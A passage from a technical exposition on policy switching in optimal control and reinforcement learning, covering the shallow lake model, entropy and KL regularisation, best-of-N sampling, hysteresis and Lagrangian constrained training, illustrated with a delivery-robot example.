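where s is the concentration of phosphorus in the water and a is the loading, the amount that farms add. The environment parameter b is the rate at which phosphorus settles to the bottom. The last term stands for the feedback, which is weak in a clean lake and strong in a polluted one. If b is below about 0.65, some constant loadings can sustain either a clean lake or a polluted one.

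A planner chooses the loading over time to maximise the discounted total of

log a − λs².

The first term is the benefit to farmers, and s² measures the harm to anglers and tourists. Wagener calls the weight on this harm c, but it appears here as λ because it is a penalty weight, as before. The symbol ρ now means the discount rate instead of an occupancy measure. Welfare at time t is multiplied by e^(−ρt), so ρ = 0.03 corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.97.

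With b = 0.55, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.03, the optimal policy has two possible destinations.

| | Clean lake | Polluted lake |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus s | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Loading a | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Welfare per unit of time | −2.5 | −3.1 |

The best plan depends on the starting state, s. If s starts below about 0.85, the planner should cut the loading sharply and then raise it gradually as the lake clears. If s starts above that, the planner should allow heavy farming and accept a polluted lake. Both plans are optimal at the threshold, called the indifference point, so lakes starting at 0.84 and 0.86 need opposite policies even though they are nearly identical.

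Giving up on a clean lake can be the planner's best choice, even though the clean lake is better in the long run. Cleaning a polluted lake requires a long period with little farming, and discounting reduces the value of the clean water that comes later. If the planner cared only about average welfare over an unlimited future, the best plan would lead to the clean state from any starting point, because this lake has b above 0.5 and can recover from any level of pollution.

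*Genesis of indifference thresholds and infinitely many indifference points* (Mohammadian Moghayer and Wagener, 2009) traces the idea of indifference points to work by Sethi, Skiba, Dechert and Nishimura in the 1970s and 1980s. In Dechert and Nishimura's models of economic growth, an economy may build up its capital or run it down to nothing, depending on how much it starts with. Many authors therefore call indifference points Skiba points, or DNSS points after all four.

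### How indifference points appear and vanish

As shown earlier, an optimal agent's cost never rises as λ increases. From any given start, the path to the polluted state has a higher total cost than the path to the clean one, so raising λ can switch the planner from polluting to cleaning but never back. The lake's indifference point can therefore move only towards higher s. A lake that starts at exactly 0.85 should become polluted if λ is slightly below 0.5 and clean if λ is slightly above.

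An indifference point can also disappear. Wagener divides the optimal policies for the discounted lake into three classes: those with a single destination, those with two destinations and an indifference point between them, and those with two destinations separated by a repeller. A repeller is a steady state that the lake moves away from on either side. Nearly identical lakes call for opposite actions from the start only if they lie on opposite sides of an indifference point. The policy is continuous at a repeller, so lakes that start close to it receive almost the same loading for a long time before they drift apart.

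Repellers usually occur when the discount rate is high. Graß (2018), in *From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat*, finds one at ρ = 0.3, b = 0.55 and λ = 3.5. At low discount rates, a planner near the boundary should commit to one course immediately. The lake can have a continuous policy with two destinations because it has no deadline and can stay exactly on the repeller forever. The robot at the obstacle cannot wait like this if it has to reach its goal by a deadline.

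As a setting varies, one class can turn into another. Three of the possible changes are easy to picture.

| What happens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An indifference point reaches a destination | Two destinations, with a jump in the policy | One destination |
| A repeller reaches a destination | Two destinations, with a continuous policy | One destination |
| An indifference point replaces a repeller | Two destinations, with a continuous policy | Two destinations, with a jump in the policy |

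In *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model*, Kiseleva and Wagener (2010) identify where the optimal solution for the lake changes in kind as its natural resilience, the weight on clean water and the discount rate vary. In *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields*, Kiseleva and Wagener (2015) extend the classification to a general class of infinite-horizon problems with one state variable. They show that the optimal movement of the state typically has only three kinds of piece: stable points, intervals leading from an unstable point to a stable one, and intervals leading from an indifference point to a stable one. They also characterise every change that typically occurs when one or two parameters vary.

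Most of these changes are "global", meaning they depend on where whole paths lead and cannot be detected from the behaviour near a single steady state. The link between such changes and indifference points goes back to Wagener's 2003 paper, *Skiba points and heteroclinic bifurcations, with applications to the shallow lake system*. A heteroclinic path starts arbitrarily close to one steady state and ends at another. For problems in discrete time, Mohammadian Moghayer and Wagener prove that an indifference point appears during a series of events involving these paths. The polluted state is the only destination on one side of a critical parameter value, while on the other side the clean state is also a destination and an indifference point lies between the two. At the critical value, infinitely many indifference points crowd towards the clean state.

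### Why the standard conditions are not enough

To solve a problem like the lake, economists usually start from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of equations that every optimal path must satisfy. A path can satisfy them and still be worse than another path from the same start, just as a function can have a peak that is not its highest. The solutions may therefore change qualitatively when the optimal policy does not, and vice versa.

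The lake shows how this happens. Let g(s) = bs − s²/(1 + s²) be the loading that would hold the phosphorus at s. A path that satisfies the conditions, starts at s with loading a and leads to a steady state has the total value

[ log a − λs² + g(s)/a − 1 ] / ρ.

For a given s, this is lowest when a = g(s), meaning the planner holds the lake steady. So a clean steady state can be optimal only if no path that satisfies the conditions and leads to the polluted state passes through the same s.

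With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.03, the equations have one steady state when b is above about 0.727 and three when b is slightly lower. At b = 0.72, one of the three is a fairly clean lake with s = 0.61. Keeping the lake there gives welfare of −1.97 per unit of time. The polluted lake eventually gives only −2.02, but moving to it from the same start gives the equivalent of −1.94 overall because the extra farming comes first. The planner therefore should not stay at the new clean steady state, even though it satisfies the conditions.

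At b = 0.65 the equations still have three steady states of the same types, but the path to the polluted state no longer extends back to the clean one. The lake can now end up in either state depending on where it starts, with an indifference point separating the two outcomes. That point appears somewhere between b = 0.72 and b = 0.65. When phosphorus settles more slowly, the lake is less useful for dumping waste, so the planner has more reason to keep it clean.

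Graß makes the same argument by comparing b = 0.65 with b = 0.75, and reports three steady states at both. With the listed values of λ and ρ, however, the equations have only one steady state at 0.75, so b = 0.72 is a safer example. Graß's conclusion that finding the optimal policy requires computing the competing paths and comparing their values still holds.

This also limits what we can learn from general classifications of critical paths. Weber (1998), in *On the Topology of Parametric Optimal Control*, describes eight typical kinds of critical path, but a critical path need not be the best one. The difficulty grows when several users share a lake and each pursues their own interest. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, note that the usual equations can then have several solutions and are not sufficient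 when the users' strategies jump. Their numerical method therefore updates the strategy and its value together.

### What noise changes

Real lakes have wet and dry years. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (Koutsimpela and Loulakis, 2023) adds random fluctuations of strength σ, in proportion to the amount of phosphorus. The best total welfare is then a smooth function of the starting state, and the optimal loading no longer jumps. When the noise is weak, the optimal loading still changes steeply near the indifference point of the model without noise.

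The starting state also no longer has a permanent influence, because large fluctuations eventually carry the lake between the clean and polluted states, and the long-run share of time it spends in each is the same from every start. A "regime switching threshold" replaces the indifference point. This threshold is a level between the two states where the lake spends relatively little time. Koutsimpela and Loulakis locate it at a minimum of the product of σ, s and the long-run probability density, which does not depend on the units used to measure phosphorus.

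More noise can remove the divide completely. With b = 0.65, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.03, a lake with weak noise is usually polluted. As σ increases, the two peaks in the long-run distribution are replaced by a single peak at a fairly clean level. But more noise also makes extreme pollution more likely. At high concentrations s, the density falls roughly as s to the power −2(1 + b/σ²). This power is −132 when σ = 0.1 but only −7.2 when σ = 0.5, so the tail is much heavier with more noise.

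Koutsimpela and Loulakis also simulated 1,000 transitions from the clean state to the polluted one with σ = 0.08. The waiting times closely followed an exponential distribution, so a lake that has been clean for a century is about as likely to flip in the coming year as one that became clean recently. A standard formula predicts the average wait from the height of the barrier between two states, but it assumes that the barrier does not depend on the noise. Here it does, because the planner adjusts the policy to the noise.

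### When the value itself jumps

At the lake's indifference point, only the policy is discontinuous. In *The Deterministic and Stochastic Shallow Lake Problem*, Kossioris, Loulakis and Souganidis (2017) prove that the best total welfare is continuous in the starting state, with or without noise, as long as σ² is less than ρ + 2b. With stronger noise, the expected welfare is minus infinity under every policy. When the condition holds, a planner who is slightly wrong about the state of the lake may choose the wrong course but will lose little welfare.

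A hard limit on the state can remove this protection. *Optimal Switching in Finite Horizon under State Constraints* (Kharroubi, 2015) studies controllers that choose among a few operating modes and pay a fee for each switch. For example, the operator of a pumped-storage power station can pump, store or generate, but must never let the reservoir overflow or run dry.

In Kharroubi's example, a controller earns 1 per unit of time in either of two modes. A height falls at speed 1 in the first mode and stays constant in the second, and it must never drop below zero. Suppose the controller starts in the first mode with 10 units of time left, and each change of mode subtracts 2 from its total. From a height of 10, the controller can stay in the first mode to the end and earn 10. From a height of 9.99, it must change mode to keep the height from dropping below zero, so it earns only 8.

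The two actions are not equally good at the point where the agent jumps from one to the other, as is also true when a tighter budget rules out the delivery robot's route C. A tiny error in measuring the height can therefore make the agent pay the full fee or break the limit. The jump also occurs far from the floor, at a height where nothing appears to be wrong.

Kharroubi proves that as penalties outside the permitted region grow without bound, the value approaches the value under a hard limit. If the penalty in this example is n times the depth below zero per unit of time, a controller that starts at a height of 10 − ε and never changes mode incurs a total penalty of nε²/2. Changing mode is better only if this penalty exceeds 2, which happens when ε > 2/√n. The best total then falls continuously from 10 to 8 over a strip of starting heights 0.2 wide when n = 100 and 0.02 wide when n = 10,000.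 Within that strip, the controller earns more by breaking the limit slightly than by paying the fee to change mode.

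## Can randomness smooth the switch away?

If a designer rewards an agent for randomness, its behavior changes continuously at a switching point instead of jumping, as long as the agent can observe its state. The change may still be too steep to tell from a jump, and each trip still follows a single strategy. With this reward, the delivery robot mixes routes because randomness itself is rewarded, whereas under a risk budget it mixed them only to use up the budget exactly.

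### From a bonus to a softmax

Let p be the probability that the robot takes a given route and J the route's penalised value: 4 for A, 7 − 0.1λ for B and 10 − 0.3λ for C. The entropy of its choice is

H = −Σ p log p,

which is 0 if the robot always takes the same route and log 3, about 1.1, if all three are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds τH to the objective, where the temperature τ sets the price of randomness:

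maximise Σ pJ + τH.

Raising one route's probability slightly changes this total at the rate J − τ(log p + 1). At the best mixture the rate is the same for every route, because otherwise the robot could gain by moving some probability from one route to another. So log p equals J/τ plus a constant, and each route's probability is proportional to exp(J/τ). This rule is known as the softmax. It gives

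odds of C against B = exp((3 − 0.2λ)/τ).

The two strategies are equally likely at λ = 15 for every temperature, so the bonus makes the switch more gradual but keeps it centered on that value.

| λ | C's share of trips, τ = 0 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 14.9 | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 15.1 | 0% | 12% | 45% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

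Raising C's share from 10% to 90% takes a change of about 22τ in λ, because the log of the odds has to rise by 4.4. That is 2.2 units at τ = 0.1 and 0.22 at τ = 0.01. With no bonus, lowering λ from 15.1 to 14.9 tripled the accident probability. The same change raises the probability only from 0.19 to 0.21 at τ = 0.1, but still more than doubles it at τ = 0.01, from 0.12 to 0.28.

The best regularised value is τ log Σ exp(J/τ), which smooths out the kinks in the upper envelope. Its slope in λ is still minus the average accident probability. Differentiating again shows that, as λ increases, this average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the accident probability across trips divided by τ. When B and C are equally likely, the variance is 0.01, so the average falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of λ at τ = 0.1 and 1 per unit at τ = 0.01.

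### The same result for longer tasks

Xu proves that entropy regularisation has this effect in any discounted MDP that meets mild continuity conditions. If no reward changes by more than δ, then at every state the total variation distance between the old and new optimal policies is at most

δ / (2τ(1 − γ)).

The proof replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version, τ log Σ exp(Q/τ). The action values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), the same bound as without the bonus. If the action values change by at most ε, the softmax probabilities change by at most ε/(2τ). Without the bonus, no constant multiple of ε bounds the change in the probabilities.

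The constant can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1 it is 500, so the bound allows a complete change of policy once rewards move by 0.002. The theorem rules out a true jump, but a designer who wants a gradual response also needs a temperature high enough for the length of the task.

### What the smoothing costs

A higher temperature makes the agent choose worse actions more often. A standard bound on the resulting loss is τ log 3 for a single choice among three routes. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that the loss shrinks much faster than this as τ falls, exponentially in 1/τ. At λ = 20, where B leads both other routes by 1, the robot loses 0.42 of penalised value at τ = 1 but only 0.00009 at τ = 0.1.

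Near a tie, smoothing causes little loss because the routes it mixes are almost equally good. With two routes, the expected loss is never more than about 0.28τ.

In a longer task the bonus can also change which strategy the agent prefers, because the agent collects it at every step. Suppose route C crosses open ground where the robot chooses ten times between two equally good ways round a stone, while B is a narrow path with no choices. C then earns an extra 10τ log 2. At τ = 0.1, this raises the weight at which the robot is equally likely to take either route from λ = 15 to about 18.5. Between those weights, the robot prefers the more dangerous route only because it offers more choices.

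*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this distortion has no limit. Adding extra states after any chosen state can make the regularised optimal policy follow any distribution over actions in that state, however bad, without changing the ordinary optimal policy.

### Smooth averages, separate trips

As with the mixtures under a risk budget, the smooth accident rate is an average over two kinds of trip. Changing λ changes only how often each route is taken. An observer would need about 400 trips at each setting to reliably tell a 45% share for C from a 55% share.

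The smoothing also depends on keeping the randomness after training. If an engineer trains the robot with a bonus but then deploys it to always take the most probable route, the jump at λ = 15 returns in full, because C is the more probable route just below 15 and B just above. Always choosing the most probable next token has the same effect on a language model's choices.

It also matters when the robot makes the random choice. A robot approaching the obstacle in the road can toss a coin once to choose a side, and pass safely on either one. If it tosses a new coin at every step, it may still be near the centre when it reaches the obstacle.

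### Pulling a policy towards a reference model

Xu notes that the most common regulariser for language models is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Let q be the reference model's probability of choosing a strategy. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal for every strategy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that this penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that favours strategies the reference model is likely to choose.

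The calculation hardly changes. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, each probability is now proportional to q exp(J/τ), so the odds of C against B are

(q_C / q_B) × exp((3 − 0.2λ)/τ).

The switch is exactly as wide as before, 22τ, but its centre moves to λ = 15 + 5τ log(q_C/q_B). If the reference takes B 99 times as often as C and τ = 0.1, the two routes are equally likely at λ = 12.7 instead of 15, so the robot adopts the dangerous route only at a lower penalty weight. If the reference took C less than about once in ten trillion trips, B would remain the more likely route even with no penalty. A reference that favoured C would raise the centre, so the robot would move to the safe route only at a higher penalty weight.

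At λ = 15, the penalised values of B and C are equal, so the odds between them match the reference's odds at any temperature. This is what Xu means by calling the penalty a tie-breaker.

Researchers disagree about whether such a penalty keeps several strategies in use. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that it does, because every action that the reference might take keeps some probability. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot guarantee it, because a large enough reward gap relative to the penalty's strength puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. The softmax formula supports both statements. With no harm penalty (λ = 0), C leads B by 3. At τ = 0.1, a reference that treats B and C equally would leave B with a positive probability, but the robot would take B on only about one trip in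 ten trillion, too rarely for anyone to see it happen.

Huang and colleagues also trained language models from two families on reasoning tasks, and accuracy eventually collapsed even with a KL penalty. They attribute the collapse to the loss of distinct reasoning strategies. A KL penalty may therefore fail to preserve the mixture that smoothing relies on, although this collapse happened during training at fixed settings and is not a switching point.

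*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for concentration, which the formula leaves out. A network may be unable to represent the ideal spread over all valid answers but can easily learn to repeat one of them. When τ is small, the best policy it can represent may therefore be close to a single answer. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the agent chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Applied to penalised values, this rule would remove the robot's switch, because C's odds against B would fall gradually from 7:6 at λ = 10 to 4:5 at λ = 20. But at λ = 15 the robot would also take the long way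 round on 27% of its trips, which would lower its average penalised value by 0.4. The rule also does not work once a route's value is negative.

### Choosing the best of N candidates

Randomness can also enter through the options an agent considers. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (Dai and Zhang, 2026) studies an agent with a continuous range of actions. At each step, the agent draws N candidate actions at random, evaluates them exactly and takes the best, with no bonus or temperature.

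Suppose two quite different actions are both optimal. The agent will almost never draw either of them exactly, so it compares the best candidate near one with the best candidate near the other, and luck decides. If one action is slightly better, luck can still overturn its lead, but only while the lead is no larger than the typical shortfall of the best candidate. Dai and Zhang prove that the choice probabilities vary continuously between 0 and 1 in a layer around the tie, and that the layer's width, measured as a difference in value, shrinks in proportion to

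N^(−1/α).

The exponent α describes how rare good candidates are. The chance that a random candidate falls short of the best possible value by less than t is proportional to tᵅ. For a smooth, rounded peak in a d-dimensional action space, sampled evenly, α = d/2. With 100 candidates, the layer is about 0.01 wide in two dimensions and about 0.2 wide in six. Even 10,000 candidates only reduce the six-dimensional width to about 0.05. An agent with many joints to control may therefore switch fairly gradually even if nobody planned it.

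Randomness smooths the switch here because the candidates vary continuously in quality. If the robot instead drew ten candidates from its list of three fixed routes, each equally likely, it would take C on 98% of trips just below λ = 15 and on 2% just above. The jump would remain, although the robot would occasionally fail to draw the best route.

Dai and Zhang give an example in which one of two exactly tied actions wins about 75% of the time, rather than half. An agent in state 1 has two optimal actions. One leads to state 2, where the agent then stays, and the other keeps it in state 1. The two have equal long-run value for a perfect agent, and candidates are equally easy to find near each. But missing the optimum by a distance x causes a loss of x in state 1 and only 0.01x in state 2.

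A sampling agent keeps making small errors, and it loses less from them in state 2. With γ = 0.95, its expected future loss is 0.47/N from state 1 and 0.10/N from state 2. Leaving therefore has a hidden advantage of 0.95 × 0.37/N, or about 0.35/N. The agent stays only if its best candidate for staying beats its best candidate for leaving by more than that, which happens about a quarter of the time. The predicted probability of leaving is 0.753, and simulations with 10,000 candidates gave 0.757.

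By the same equations, the two actions become equally likely only when leaving is worse by about 4.7/N. An agent that chooses from random candidates therefore switches at a slightly different setting from an optimal agent, and it favours the strategy in which its own later mistakes do less harm. Both the layer and this shift in the setting shrink to zero as N grows.

### When the agent cannot see its state

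Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that a softmax policy can still change in kind as the temperature varies. The agents in this work are reactive, meaning that they have no memory and act only on their latest observation, which may be wrong or incomplete. They pay a price τ for each unit of information that their actions carry about their observations. (Fox uses the inverse, β = 1/τ.)

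The optimal policy again has the form q exp(J/τ), but q is now the agent's own average behaviour instead of a fixed reference. This change alone can undo the smoothing. If the delivery robot makes the same observation at the start of every trip, its choice of route carries no information about what it observed, so it incurs no penalty for always taking the best one. It then switches abruptly at λ = 15 at any temperature.

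Fox's simplest example has a different cause. An agent can go left or right and earns 1 whenever it changes sides, but it cannot see which side it is on. If its policy is the same at every step, the best it can do is choose each side with equal probability, which earns 0.5 on average. With a clock it can alternate and earn 1 at every step, but the information it takes from the clock then counts against it.

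Suppose the agent goes right with probability (1 + m)/2 on even ticks and (1 − m)/2 on odd ones. Its average reward is (1 + m²)/2, and for small m the information penalty is about τm²/2. When τ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the gain in reward, so the coin toss (m = 0) is best. When τ falls below 1, the agent does better by alternating, and the best m satisfies m = tanh(m/τ). This is a period-doubling bifurcation, in which the policy goes from being the same at every step to repeating every two steps.

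| Temperature τ | Right on even ticks | Right on odd ticks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 59% | 41% | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 24% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

The policy changes continuously with τ, but infinitely fast at τ = 1, so no bound like Xu's can hold there. A tiny bonus can also make the policy truly jump below τ = 1, where going right on odd ticks is exactly as good as going right on even ones, because a bonus for either breaks the tie. At τ = 0.9, the probability of going right on even ticks would jump from 24% to 76% as the bonus switched from odd ticks to even ones.

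The smoothing argument fails here because it requires the value of an action to depend only on the state and what follows. An agent that cannot see its state must judge an action by where it probably is, which depends on its own earlier choices. Going right on even ticks makes going left on odd ticks more valuable, and vice versa. The average reward therefore curves upwards as the two probabilities move apart, like the robot's objective when the curvature k was positive. At probability 1/2, entropy adds a downward curvature of 4τ, so it removes the jump only if τ is greater than k/4. In this example k = 4, so the threshold is 1. In an MDP where the agent sees its state, the reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so any positive temperature removes the jump.

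The coin toss remains the best unchanging policy below τ = 1, but Fox's planning algorithm moves away from it after the slightest disturbance and settles on alternation. Fox notes that policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, can generally find unchanging policies like the coin toss.

In a second example, closer to a real machine, a robot carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. Its location sensor is correct 88% of the time and its load sensor 70% of the time, and each action fails with probability 0.2. As the penalty on information falls, the computed policy first repeats every two steps and then every four. The clock becomes a better guide than the load sensor to whether the robot is loaded, and later a better guide than the location sensor to where it is. In the limit, the robot unloads on schedule even when its sensors indicate that it is empty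 or at the wrong end.

Fox conjectures that larger systems could go through a cascade of such doublings and end in chaos, but gives no example. Giving an agent memory does not rule out these bifurcations in principle, because an agent with memory is equivalent to a reactive agent that observes its own stored notes as part of the world.

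## Does turning the setting back undo the switch?

An optimal agent returns to its old strategy when the setting returns, because its policy depends only on the current setting. An agent that improves its policy in small steps may keep a strategy long after a better one exists. It then switches at one value as the setting rises and at a different value as the setting falls. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

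### Ties and folds

In the pothole example, a robot at position x has the penalised value −x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx, where b is the advantage of passing on the right. When a = 1, the best position jumps from left to right at b = 0. A robot that only makes small adjustments stays on the left for as long as there is a peak there. That peak vanishes at a fold, where it merges with the valley beside it, so the slope and the curvature are both zero:

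x³ − ax − b = 0 and 3x² = a.

Together these give b = −2x³, so 27b² = 4a³. With a = 1, the folds are at b = ±0.385.

| Advantage b | Best side | Local learner, b rising | Local learner, b falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Left | Left | Left |
| −0.3 | Left | Left | Right |
| 0.3 | Right | Left | Right |
| 0.5 | Right | Right | Right |

At b = 0.385 the local learner moves from 0.58 on the left to 1.15 on the right, and its penalised value jumps by 0.75. An optimal agent's value doesn't jump, because the agent switches at the tie, where the two sides have equal value. The local learner's movement follows dx/dt = b + x − x³, a standard example of hysteresis. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) uses this equation to test whether a neural model can learn to steer a system around a hysteresis loop.

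Some switches cannot be undone with the setting that caused them. If b can never fall below −0.3, changing b alone will not bring back a robot that has moved to the right. Changing a second setting may still do so. With b at −0.3, partly filling the pothole until a drops below about 0.85 removes the right-hand peak. The robot then moves to the left and stays there when a returns to 1.

Random variation in training can also carry a learner across the valley early. On the left, the climb out is 0.25 high at the tie, 0.025 at b = 0.3 and zero at the fold, so noise should narrow the loop. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026), on deep linear networks, notes that such escapes are possible but rare, so hysteresis is observed. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain some sudden improvements at a fixed setting.

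For the delivery robot, a loop occurs only if the objective curves upwards between the two routes. Adding the term kp²/2 with positive k made it do so. Here p is the probability of going straight across (C) instead of past the edge (B). With k = 1, C remains a local optimum until λ rises to 20, and B remains one until λ falls to 15. The two routes tie at λ = 17.5. In the original problem k = 0, so both limits are 15 and there is no loop.

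Slow learning can look like hysteresis even when k = 0. Under ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax policy, the log-odds of C change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when the robot almost never tries C. At λ = 14, a robot that starts by taking C on one trip in 1,000 needs about 5,000 steps of size 1 to reach an even split, and one that starts at one trip in a million needs about 5 million. Changing λ more slowly would shrink the loop caused by slow learning towards zero, but the loop at k = 1 would remain.

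### Following a path until it ends

Numerical methods for tracing solutions have the same difficulty at folds. A path-following method solves a problem at one value of a parameter, changes the parameter slightly, and starts its next search from the old solution. *Pathfollowing with Jumps in the Set of Local Minimizers* (Guddat, Vazquez and Jongen, 1990) treats problems in which the parameter runs from 0 to 1. The method works well while the solution moves gradually, but beyond a fold there is no solution near the old one. The method must then jump, for example by climbing from the fold to another peak and following that one. If the permitted choices near the old solution have disappeared, climbing may be impossible, and the method has to search elsewhere for a permitted choice.

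If an engineer retrains an agent from its previous policy after each change in the penalty weight, the policy at a given weight may depend on whether the weight was rising or falling.

### Evidence from trained models

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration, using models that learn without access to correct answers. The model answers a question many times and earns reward when its answers agree. This reward tends to make the model collapse onto one answer, so Hwang and Hwang add a term, with coefficient c, that pulls the policy back towards equal probabilities.

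With n possible answers, an even spread is stable when c is above 1/n. If one answer has probability M and the others are equally likely, the two forces balance when

c = nM(1 − M)/(n − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, so no collapsed policy can persist once c exceeds n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278. Scoring agreement within groups of 16 samples lowers them to 0.0875 and 0.243.

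Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using 64 questions with ten options each. They changed c gradually over 900 training steps and repeated the test with four random seeds. As c rose, the collapsed model spread out again at 0.240 to 0.243. As c fell, the spread-out model collapsed at 0.103 to 0.119. Between these ranges, the model could be either collapsed or spread out at the same value of c, depending on which state it had started in.

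The width of the loop depended on the training algorithm. In a small network with 256 ordered actions, the predicted folds were at c = 0.143 and 0.283. Most spread-out policies stayed spread out at c = 0.16 under plain gradient descent, but under AdamW, an optimiser whose steps do not shrink when the gradient is mostly noise, they did so only when c was at least 0.20. Collapsed policies recovered at 0.28 under both. The loop disappeared when Hwang and Hwang divided the reward signal, but not the exploration term, by the reward's standard deviation. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, also divides the reward signal this way but not its KL penalty.

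This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce hysteresis, but the setting was an exploration coefficient and the task had no safety constraint. The reward was also unusual because expected agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities, which curves upwards as one answer becomes more likely. This gave the task a built-in version of positive k, a source of hysteresis that an agent with fixed rewards lacks. The 64 questions also shared parameters and mostly changed together, so each run amounts to one observation.

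Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps with the method's main coefficient, β, at 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. On three logic questions, where a positive score means the model favours the correct answer, the first group averaged 0.29 and the second −0.12.

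The second group had twice as much training, and no group spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the difference. There were only five seeds, and a rank-based test gave p = 0.06. Pollanen also treats a larger β as stronger pressure to change, whereas in the usual derivation of DPO, β multiplies the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Other examples come from networks with a penalty on large weights and from groups of learners. In *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks whose training continued from an earlier network stayed accurate at stronger penalties than freshly initialised networks did. Near the transition, only some of the fresh networks reached the accurate solution. Retraining from scratch therefore removes the influence of earlier settings but does not guarantee the optimum.

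*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (2025) simulates people learning whether to get vaccinated, and finds that the vaccination rate at a given cost can depend on whether the cost has been rising or falling. This effect disappears at high temperatures, when choices are more random. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), raising one player's temperature and then restoring it leaves a two-player game in a different equilibrium. In both cases, the value of a choice depends on what others do, so a common choice can reinforce itself.

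None of these experiments moves a risk budget or a penalty for harm up and down in a single trained agent. The case for hysteresis in constrained agents therefore rests on theory and on results from related problems.

### When the algorithm sets the penalty

Algorithms that learn λ change the setting themselves throughout training. After each round they apply

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

where C is the current policy's expected cost and α is a step size.

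Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.20 and finds the best single route for each λ. At λ = 14.95 it takes route C, straight across, with an accident probability of 0.30. With α = 1, λ then rises to 15.05, and the robot switches to route B, with an accident probability of 0.10. This brings λ back to 14.95, and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds, the robot averages an accident probability of 0.20 and a reward of 8.5, the same as the best mixture, but no single policy in the sequence has that accident probability. The engineer deploys B or C depending on when training stops. With a smaller α, λ stays closer to 15, but the robot still alternates between the two routes.

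The average has to meet the budget eventually. Each update raises λ by at least α(C − d), so after T rounds

average cost − d ≤ (λ at the end − λ at the start)/(αT).

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. Starting from λ = 0 with α = 1, the robot spends its first 150 rounds on route C while λ climbs to 15. After 1,500 rounds, its average accident probability is still about 0.21.

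Hysteresis makes the cycle longer. With k = 1, the robot stays on C for about 50 rounds while λ climbs from 15 to 20, then on B for about 50 rounds while λ falls back. An engineer who checked only the last 20 rounds might see a steady accident probability of 0.10 and conclude that training had settled safely.

### Average and last-iterate convergence

Average-iterate convergence guarantees cover the average performance of all the policies produced during training, while last-iterate guarantees cover the final policy, which is normally the one an engineer deploys. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that policies can repeatedly break the constraint without this showing in the average.

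An engineer can turn an average guarantee into a deployable policy by storing every policy and picking one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average across random draws. If the delivery robot draws a new policy for each trip, its overall accident rate is 0.20. If an engineer draws one policy and installs it permanently, the robot's accident rate is either 0.10 or 0.30.

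Changing the policy gradually does not alone stop the oscillation. Suppose the robot adjusts z, the log-odds of C against B, at the rate η(3 − 0.2λ), while λ changes at the rate α(C − d). When λ reaches 15, the robot is usually taking one route too often, so λ keeps moving and overshoots. In continuous time, z and λ circle the solution forever.

An entropy bonus with temperature τ adds −ητz to the rate at which z changes. Near the solution, this gives the equation of a damped spring:

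z″ + ητz′ + 0.01ηα z = 0.

The oscillation now dies out at any positive τ, but it overshoots unless τ is at least 0.2√(α/η). This threshold is 0.2 when the step sizes are equal and about 2.2 when α/η = 117. At that higher temperature and λ = 15, the robot would also take the long way round on a fifth of its trips.

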